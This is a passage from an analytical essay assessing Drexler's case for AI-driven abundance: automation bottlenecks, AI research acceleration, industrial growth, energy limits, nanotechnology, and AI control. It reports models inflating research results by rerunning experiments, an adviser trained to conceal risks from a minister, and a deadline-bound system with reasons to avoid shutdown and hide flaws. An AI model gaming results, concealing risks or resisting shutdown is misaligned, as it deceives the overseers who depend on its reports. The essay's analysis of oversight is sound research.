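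speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

When s is so large that the accelerated work takes no time at all, only 1 / (1 − p) remains.

| Share of the work accelerated | Speed-up if that share runs ten times faster | Speed-up if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

Suppose each of the pump's five stages takes a year, and the development stage is a trial with patients that AI cannot shorten. If the other four stages became instant, the project would take one year instead of five. A thousandfold speed-up would require going from first sketch to improved model, including the trial, in under two days.

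Drexler is therefore right that 90 per cent automation would be disruptive, but he should not treat the remaining 10 per cent as a distraction, at least when his argument about incentives supposes that total wealth could grow a thousandfold. If people still had to supply a tenth of today's effort for each product, the present workforce could make at most ten times as much, however many robots it had. To make a thousand times as much, it would have to cut that remaining effort from 10 per cent of today's level to 0.1 per cent.

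Bypass avoids the limit when it removes the slow step, because the formula applies only if that step remains. In one of Drexler's examples, the difficulty of designing protein molecules long held up attempts to build intricate molecular devices, but AI methods have recently bypassed this difficulty. Chemists still have to make and test each protein, so those steps now limit how fast the work can go.

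Engineers can sometimes remove most of a delay. For example, manufacturers can test whether a device will survive a year on the shelf without waiting a year. A common rule of thumb is that materials age twice as fast for every ten degrees of extra warmth, so a sample stored at 55°C instead of 25°C ages eight times as fast, or a year in about six and a half weeks. But nobody can speed up a patient's year like this, so a trial of how children fare after a year with the pump takes a year. AI might predict the result well enough for regulators to accept a shorter trial, but somebody would first have to check such predictions against full-length trials.

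Even if a fixed delay limits how soon each product arrives, many products can be developed at the same time. A company with enough money and volunteers could start testing a hundred pumps every year and, after the initial delay, get a hundred results every year. A hypercapable world could therefore produce a thousand times as much while some of its products still took years to develop. This supports Drexler's argument about abundance more than his argument about security, because a state under threat needs particular defences by a particular date.

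### Where software projects get stuck

Software is a good test of this because it needs no factories and programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which avoided comparing adopters with undetected AI users.

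The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on a task. Developers who used all three recorded 180 per cent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. The effect was much smaller for finished work than for small units of work. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold, and pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, rose two and a half times. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent.

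Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people. Somebody has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready, and AI has done less to speed up those jobs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how well more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At zero it doesn't help at all, as a fifth wheel does nothing for a car without an engine. Below one, even an unlimited supply of code produces a limited gain, which in their model is

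(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 per cent. If σ is 0.25 and θ is 0.9, unlimited code would multiply output by only about 2.2.

Amdahl's law gives a tenfold gain for what looks like the same case, because the calculation assumes that people can change jobs. In a team of ten, for example, nine might write code while one reviews it. If AI writes all the code and everybody becomes a reviewer, the team can complete ten times as much work. If the nine keep asking AI for more code instead, the one reviewer soon has more than they can handle. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later steps fixed, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification, so their formula describes a team that has not yet reorganised. The team could reach Drexler's tenfold gain after reorganising, provided that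 the nine programmers can become good reviewers.

The number of releases may understate the benefit. If pull requests grew by a factor of 2.5 and releases by a factor of 1.3, the average release may contain nearly twice as many changes, and its users may be better off. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, even though most had been getting more new apps since mid-2025. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also misses most software that companies write for their own use.

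The seventeenfold rise in lines of code looks odd beside these results. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, a reader argued that if work other than coding took half of people's time and strictly limited the rest, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, provided that people wasted none of it. A much larger rise suggests that many of the new lines got less thought and review than the old ones, or that nobody needed them.

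Counts of pull requests can mislead too. Suppose a company orders its developers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. The developers could comply by splitting each change into two smaller ones, without giving users any more software.

### Where AI research gets stuck

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, and some now measure their progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring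 training runs, but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Improving the agents' weaker skill, coding, would speed up research more than improving their monitoring. If a researcher splits the week equally between the two kinds of task, does whatever the agents fail at, and spends no time spotting their failures, the researcher's remaining work is 48 per cent of what it was, a speed-up of about 2.1 times. Perfect monitoring would raise the speed-up only to 2.7, while a coding success rate of 79 per cent would raise it to 4.8. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* suggests that tasks that resist automation could slow progress, because they take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do more of everything else. Agents at OpenAI already do 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of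 human labour.

Inventing a new method is harder for AI than either of those tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human discovery they had never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave each of two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised AI chip but no internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

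Both models reported inflated results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human researcher would therefore have to check all of their work, which uses up some of the time the models save. Newer models whose training data probably described the technique came closer but still fell short, so a lack of ideas cannot be the whole problem.

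Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. One technique and two papers are a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year earlier would have done far worse.

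AI can speed up research considerably without inventing much. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. By Amdahl's law, work goes twice as fast when half of it becomes instant, so agents that are good at engineering but bad at inventing could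 account for a doubling.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the steps that AI cannot shorten, some of which may not be visible yet. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, warns that researchers often fail to notice a bottleneck until it holds them up.

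Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers discuss most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI, and computing power means what researchers use for experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for them, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

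This model sets no limit on the speed-up, because it assumes an elasticity of exactly one, so enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. With computing power fixed, however, a thousandfold speed-up would take about 285,000 times as much labour. With an elasticity of 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, no amount of labour would be enough. Disagreement about how far AI can accelerate research is largely disagreement about this elasticity, which nobody has measured well for research.

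The evidence is even thinner for laboratories and factories, which matter most to Drexler's case. He cites a study at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, in which researchers used an OpenAI model for several days on problems in fusion, control theory and materials discovery. They reported "good to excellent" increases in their productivity. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and several days is too short to find out whether a new material works.

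*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress outside software. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that programmers have put an enormous amount of their work online, while most other trades have only described theirs. For example, an AI company has little data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and cannot find out by simulation, because the answer depends on how soldiers and enemies respond. On this view, an automated laboratory cut off from the world would improve its test scores without becoming much more useful, and adaptation, the last of Drexler's stages, would limit the speed of all the others.

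Reed calls his own claims bombastic, and he may underestimate how much experience AI can collect once many people use it. A manufacturer with a million pumps in use gathers a million patient-years of data in a year, more than any clinical trial could. But that data will not show a fault that takes ten years to appear, because none of the patients will have worn the pump that long.

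## How far and how fast could physical production grow?

Even if new products are slow to develop, production of existing ones could still grow greatly. In the 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler uses a thousandfold increase as an example and contrasts it with the world economy's typical growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. He does not derive the figure from any estimate of what mines, factories and power stations could do, so testing it requires other sources.

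At a steady annual growth rate g, output grows a thousandfold in

years = ln 1,000 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 67 years | 201 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 9 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every 20 months | 1.7 years | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |

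People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often argue for growth rates above 30 per cent, which no large economy has ever sustained. But growth rates have jumped before. Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, divides human history into three periods of steady growth. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Three periods are a small sample to extrapolate from. The sceptic in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate about AI and growth, also points out that the world has absorbed several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution without explosive growth.

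### Machines that build machines

AI might differ from electricity and computers by letting people manufacture workers. Those technologies made each worker more productive, but there was still little point in building factories faster than people could staff them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, and could therefore also run robots.

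A simple example shows how reinvesting more output could speed up growth. Suppose an economy has machines worth 100 that produce goods worth 80 a year, while wear and tear destroys machines worth 13. People consume 64, or four-fifths of the output, roughly the share they consume today. The remaining 16 replaces the 13 lost to wear and adds 3 to the stock, so the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If robots could staff any number of factories, the owners could put all 80 into new machines. After replacing the worn-out ones, the stock would grow by 67 per cent a year and double in about 16 months, even without better machines.

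Binder does this calculation for the real economy with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Using the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. If its owners reinvested only half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night.

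Other researchers have reached similar figures. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from the technical series behind Binder's article, lists several earlier estimates of about a year, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to go through three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all of these estimates assume full automation, the assumption most in doubt. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

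Even with suitable AI, growth would start slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If the first doubling took four years and the other nine took a year each, a thousandfold expansion would take 13 years instead of ten.

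Robot production would have to grow much faster than it does now to match Binder's scenario, which has tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that robot output currently doubles about every three years. At that pace, reaching even 20 million a year from today's level would take about ten doublings, or 30 years. The supply of precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, and in Binder's scenario investors would invest heavily in such parts.

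### What the fastest factories would wait for

Many economists doubt explosive growth because the slowest input may hold back all the others. Binder's model already allows for this, since it assumes that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Energy is the tightest constraint in the model. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that even if energy were free, the shortest possible doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

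The dispute is therefore about whether the tables list every input that matters. They list electricity and steel, but not planning permission or neighbours' willingness to live beside a smelter. They also describe the economy in a single period. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. His accuracy over five years of modest growth is weak evidence that the tables could predict what an economy would need to grow a thousandfold.

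Binder argues that even if one task in 20 resisted automation, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, provided everyone moved to the remaining work. He expects automation to cover the remaining tasks by then. This is reasonable, but it relies on research, while the rest of his calculation assumes that technology stands still. Twentyfold growth is also only a little over four doublings, well short of the about ten needed for thousandfold growth.

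A commenter on the first part of the series argued that the most advanced computer chips might be the bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because they are so complex to make and new plants take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by building more chip plants. He conceded that his tables might not show the problem because they group chipmaking into a broader industry.

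Growth models with a slowest input often measure something different from Binder's. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that growth can stay modest even when machines take over most tasks, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Suppose people spend 80 per cent of their money on goods that machines can make and 20 per cent on care, teaching and other services that they want from people. Suppose also that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If goods increase a thousandfold and services not at all, the total value to consumers rises by a factor of

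1 / (0.8 / 1,000 + 0.2) ≈ 5

Binder would not dispute this calculation, which has the same form as Amdahl's law. He counts tonnes and kilowatt-hours because he thinks military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. A country could therefore make a thousand times as much steel while its people felt about five times better off. Drexler's "resources" could mean physical output or how well off people are, and his case is much stronger if he means physical output.

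It is also unclear who would want so much. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A thousandfold expansion could be up to a hundred times that. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that factories can keep building factories whether or not anyone wants the products, and that arms races and projects to remake the world have no natural limit. That may be true, but those uses would not make rivals feel safe.

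Even if demand and inputs were plentiful, it would still be unclear how hard particular things are to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about what it would take to build particular technologies. The essay proposes that researchers pick one technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time and resources required. It names only one public example of such work, Binder's study of solar power, and gives no estimates of its own. It therefore shows that claims about what AI could build in a year or two mostly lack a supporting calculation, but not that large projects would be slow.

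Binder's solar study is an example of such a calculation. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it recovers that energy in ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than about a tenth a day. Today's panels take around a year to recover their energy, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades outdoors. Binder instead designs a thin plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would recover its energy in about ten days. He calculates that the system and the factories that make it could double in 13 to 16 days, though this excludes the time spent moving materials between factories. The design depends on parts that nobody yet makes at scale, including a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds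 of hours.

The short lifetime also means that a larger system needs more replacement material each year. The film and its fixings weigh about 100 grams per square metre, so covering an area the size of Australia would take roughly 750 million tonnes, and replacing it would take the same amount again every year. The world now produces between 400 and 500 million tonnes of plastic a year.

### Heat, sunlight and land

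Suppose a thousandfold expansion needed a thousand times as much energy. People use about 620 exajoules of primary energy a year, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion losses. Divided by the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is about 20 terawatts. A thousand times as much is 20,000 terawatts. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, and the Earth's surface measures 510 million square kilometres, so

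2 × 10¹⁶ watts / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 39 watts per square metre

Binder puts current use at 18 terawatts, which would give 35 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so the waste heat would be about ten times as large. The Earth now absorbs and re-emits about 240 watts per square metre. To get rid of another 39, it would have to warm by roughly 10°C even if nothing else changed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the actual warming would be a good deal greater.

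This calculation applies to energy that people add to the Earth's surface, whether from coal, uranium, nuclear fusion or satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add no heat overall, provided that they are no darker than the ground they cover, because the ground would have turned the sunlight it absorbed into heat anyway. With a panel in place, part of that energy becomes heat in the factory that uses the electricity.

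A solar panel is usually darker than the ground in a pale desert. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, averaged over day and night. If sand reflects 35 per cent and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand. At the efficiency Binder assumes, it delivers 40 watts of electricity, so the extra heat it adds to the planet exceeds the electricity it generates. The extra heat would be small over dark soil or water, and people could offset some of it by whitening roofs and roads.

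Solar power avoids most of the heat problem, but it requires land. The last column of the table assumes 40 watts of electricity per square metre everywhere, which overestimates the output of cloudy and polar regions.

| Power | Multiple of today's use | Heat added if it does not come from sunlight on Earth | Area of panels that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | 1 | 0.04 watts per square metre | A third of one per cent of all land |
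| 300 terawatts | 15 | 0.6 | 5% of all land, about the size of Australia |
| 6,000 terawatts | 300 | 12 | All land |
| 20,000 terawatts | 1,000 | 39 | The whole planet, including the oceans |

Better panels would help, but not enough. Part 4 of Binder's series assumes panels that are 25 per cent efficient and gives a theoretical limit of about 46 per cent for panels of this type. At that limit, panels covering all the land on Earth would yield about 11,000 terawatts. The panels in his design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

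A thousandfold expansion on Earth is therefore possible only if each unit of value takes much less energy. If people were willing to cover 5 per cent of the land with solar panels, they would have 15 times today's power, and each unit of value would still have to take about 67 times less energy than now. Electrification would perhaps halve the energy needed, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy in fuel. Heavy industry offers little further saving, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. Most of the gain would have to come from things whose value does not depend on their weight, such as medicines, software and better designs, or from products that do the same job with far less material.

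Production could also move off the Earth. In his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler listed energy on the scale of the solar system, 10²⁶ watts, among the things that physics makes realistic. That is about five trillion times what people use now. The factories would have to stay in space, because power sent down to Earth would become heat here. Drexler accepted that planners would not take this seriously, and offered very cheap solar power on Earth as a credible substitute. Solar power on Earth supports an expansion of ten or twenty times much better than one of a thousand. If the economy doubled every year and used as much energy per unit of output as it does today, it would need solar panels covering an area the size of Australia within four years.

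### Building with molecules

Drexler's older answer to limits of this kind was atomically precise manufacturing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he described a nanofactory, a machine the size of a desktop or larger that would take in simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Vast numbers of tiny devices inside it would bring reactive molecules together in precise positions so that they bonded into small parts. Larger devices would join these into bigger parts, and so on up to finished products, including the parts of another nanofactory.

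In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that such systems could build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and double the stock of production machinery in the same time. This limit applies only to the machines and assumes that something else powers them. By Binder's figures, even the thinnest solar film takes at least 1.24 megajoules per square metre to make, however good the factory. At 40 watts per square metre, the film needs almost nine hours of average sunlight to generate that much energy. Allowing for the rest of the system, Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days for nanotechnology that runs entirely on local sunlight. He expects weeks if the power must be stored overnight and sent across a country.

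Nanofactories would not use much less energy per kilogram either. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that they might need five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, which he compared to the energy needed to make metals from ore. Their advantage would be in the products, because materials without flaws could be far stronger. Drexler expects such materials to cut the mass of spacecraft by a factor of ten or more.

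The case for feasibility begins with living cells, which contain molecular machines that build proteins to exact specifications. Drexler argues that engineers could imitate this with stiffer materials, and that they can calculate how much heat would jostle the parts and how often errors would occur. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, became his best-known opponent. In 2001 Smalley argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need fingers too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his devices would hold reactive molecules and guide them together, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that no living thing makes steel or silicon crystals.

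Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley's objection was to a machine Drexler had not designed. Smalley's point about water is harder to dismiss, because Drexler's plan starts with soft, protein-like devices in water and ends with hard machines in a dry chamber. Open Philanthropy reports in its review that the physicist Richard Jones doubted that the soft systems could lead to the hard ones. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thought the method would work with only a limited range of materials. Nobody the reviewers interviewed considered the exchange between Drexler and Smalley conclusive.

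The most authoritative assessment is still the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for the US Congress. Its committee explained that when parts assemble themselves with no way to correct mistakes, the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. If one joining step in a million goes wrong, an object with a million parts comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Even a cube of diamond less than a thousandth of a millimetre across can contain a billion atoms. Drexler's designs are meant to avoid such errors by guiding the molecules, and the committee acknowledged that guiding parts and sorting out bad ones can greatly reduce them.

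Drexler now describes the committee's recommendations as "favorable" in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. Parts of the report support him. The committee said that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, identified no specific error in them, and compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's on rockets, though also to studies of space elevators. But it found the ideas hard to evaluate, citing the "lack of experimental demonstrations of many of the key underlying concepts". It wrote that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems, and the best route for research, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding, but for investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations.

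"Favorable" therefore fairly describes the advice on research but misdescribes the verdict on feasibility. The committee could not predict the qualities that determine whether a nanofactory would make cars or only tiny, very expensive objects. Drexler has not hidden these caveats. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), a copy of one of his blog posts, includes them when it reproduces the committee's closing paragraph.

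AI has since expanded what protein design can do, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as the first stage of his plan. In 2024, Rohith Krishna and colleagues published RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an AI system that models proteins together with other molecules, and used a related program to design proteins that bind chosen small molecules. The following year, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed working enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. These results are steps towards placing reactive molecules where engineers want them, but the designed proteins are still soft molecules in water, so they don't answer Smalley's objection. Drexler writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices.

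His forecasts here have become cautious. In 2015 he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, and he was right. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed at a 1 to 2 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI. The robots and automated research he now bases his case on also suggest that production could grow, but by less than nanofactories would allow. Without products that are much lighter and stronger than today's, a thousandfold expansion on Earth is much harder to fit within the available energy.

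### Permission to build

People may also refuse to have all this built near them. Binder accepts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because "someone would say yes." If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories and their profits will go to a neighbouring state. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

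This argument works best for things that can go almost anywhere. If one county rejects a data centre over noise or water use, the company can ask another that has land, power and a fast connection. But a power line has to cross every county between the power station and the city. If it crosses 20 counties and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is only 12 per cent. Opponents who cannot keep data centres out of the country may therefore still be able to delay the electricity they need by blocking power lines.

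Governments can overrule local objections, and many do so for railways and reservoirs. They could also pay people to accept construction. Drexler assumes that what counts about wealth is the proportion by which it grows, which suggests that the price of consent would rise as people became richer. A household with an income of $100,000 might accept a pylon for $10,000. With an income of $1 million, it would want about $100,000, the same share of its income. Greater wealth alone would therefore not make consent cheaper relative to everything else, though quieter machines and buried cables might.

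Finding acceptable sites also becomes harder as building goes on. The first solar fields can go where hardly anyone lives, but panels covering an area the size of Australia could not all avoid farms, towns and nature reserves. Waiting for permission matters more when the economy can grow faster. During a four-year application, output could grow sixteenfold if it could double every year, compared with about 15% if it doubled every 20 years.

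## Would AI on this scale stay under human direction?

Estimates of how far production could grow assume that the machines build what people ask for. If AI systems pursued aims of their own, a thousandfold increase in capacity would mostly expand what those systems could do rather than what people could do, no matter who was supposed to be in charge. Drexler argues that people can get what they want from very capable AI without building anything that has lasting aims, and that normal AI development already tends that way, though he does not claim that all advanced AI will be steerable.

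### Intelligence as a resource

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler contrasts two pictures of AI. In the "creature frame", a powerful AI is a single being that looks after itself and resists its limits. In the "resource frame", AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct, more like a supply of electricity than an animal. He thinks people adopt the creature frame because, until recently, every intelligent thing they had met was an animal.

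Drexler's case starts from his distinction between the ability to learn and the ability to perform. Developers routinely separate the two when they train a model, freeze it and run identical copies. In his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. The company collects experience from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car, so the cars do not each learn to drive. Developers can test a frozen version at length before release, and the model itself will not change while it works. But freezing a model also preserves any bad habit it learned in training, and a frozen model can still behave differently in different situations, just as a fixed chess program makes different moves in different positions.

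Drexler next argues that selection shapes AI systems differently from animals. Evolution kept the animals that survived and bred, so a drive to stay alive underlies everything else an animal does. AI developers keep whatever settings make a model perform best at its tasks, and they do not normally reward it for surviving. Drexler compares this with farmers breeding dairy cows for milk and docility, which produced an animal that would do badly in the wild.

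Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that natural selection will favour badly programmed systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and AI, disputes this, arguing that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems if people plan the selection intelligently. The paper also grants that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could seriously endanger human societies. The comparison with cows therefore holds only while people decide which systems to copy, and part of what Drexler needs to show is that people would keep making that decision.

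Models can also pick up human motives from their training text, since much of it was written by people who want to live, win and get rich. Drexler accepts this, but he regards the resulting behaviour as a learned pattern that certain contexts trigger and further training can change, whereas the drive to survive shapes everything about an animal. He worries more that developers will select AI for pleasing people, and that it will do so in ways that harm them, as social media feeds already do.

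### Services with deadlines

The 2019 report describes what Drexler called comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that together could perform any task, including developing new services. One might translate, another might design aircraft, and a third might build and test a system for a job that nobody had automated. Drexler argued that a single general agent would add little, because people value AI for the tasks it performs and services could perform all of them.

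Most of these tasks have a natural end, so an argument called instrumental convergence applies less to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a system with almost any long-term goal would do better if it gained resources and avoided being switched off. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, gave a similar example of a machine that turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery in order to play the best possible chess. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but a program whose only goal is to translate one sentence would waste time by acquiring extra resources.

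*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, separates two claims that people often merge: that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, and that superintelligent agents will actually seek it. Drexler can accept the first claim for lasting goals and still deny that a system whose job has a fixed end date will try to take over anything.

A deadline limits how long the incentive lasts but does not remove it. A system that must obtain a building permit by Friday has no use for a power station next year, but it has a reason to stay switched on until Friday and to keep quiet about a crack in the foundations. Someone else therefore has to check for such problems, and Drexler's later work is largely about how to arrange those checks.

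### Building a vaccine plant

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler proposes organising AI systems much as people already organise large projects. He calls this an open agency because its plans are visible rather than hidden inside one agent. He thinks it suits tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, and a vaccine plant involves some of both. Suppose a health ministry wants a plant that can make 100 million doses a year, built within two years for at most $600 million.

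| Role | Who fills it | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The ministry | It fixes the number of doses, the date and the budget | Law and public money |
| Proposing | Several competing AI systems | One would enlarge an old plant, another would build a new one, and a third would buy ready-made modules | A proposal is only a document, and the ministry discards most of them |
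| Criticising | Other AI systems | One finds that the cheapest plan relies on a single supplier of filters | Critics cannot approve or change a plan |
| Choosing | The minister, with human and AI advisers | The minister picks the modules and asks for a second filter supplier | The options on offer |
| Acting | Many AI systems and contractors | One orders tanks while another designs the ventilation | Each has a deadline, a budget and limited authority |
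| Monitoring | Separate AI systems and human inspectors | They compare deliveries and test batches with the plan | They report to the ministry and not to the builders |

If the tanks arrive late, the ministry asks for a new plan. No system has a stake in keeping the old one, because it allowed for changes from the start. Human approval also adds less delay than it might seem to, since drug regulators would insist on inspections anyway.

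In the 2019 report, Drexler addresses a standard worry that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He answers that medical research consists of many different jobs, and nobody needs to give them all to one system. Likewise, kidnapping people would not help the system that orders tanks for the vaccine plant do its job.

The ministry also needs honest advice, and whether it gets it depends on how developers score the advisers. Suppose a plan would be worth $200 million to the ministry. If the adviser describes it honestly, the minister has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it, and if the adviser hides the risk of delay, the chance rises to 90 per cent. A developer who scores advice by its expected results would use

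score = chance of acceptance × value if carried out

Honesty then scores 100 and concealment scores 180, so training would teach the adviser to conceal. Drexler suggests scoring each plan only on its value if carried out, which is 200 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the minister. But nobody observes the value of a plan that the minister rejects, so somebody has to estimate it, and an adviser could learn to impress the estimator instead. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be the most flattering.

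Critics can protect the ministry only if they do not all make the same mistakes. If each of three critics misses one dangerous flaw in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one flaw in 1,000. But suppose half of each critic's misses are flaws that none of them can see, perhaps because they all learned from the same text. All three then miss about one flaw in 20, and adding more critics would hardly help.

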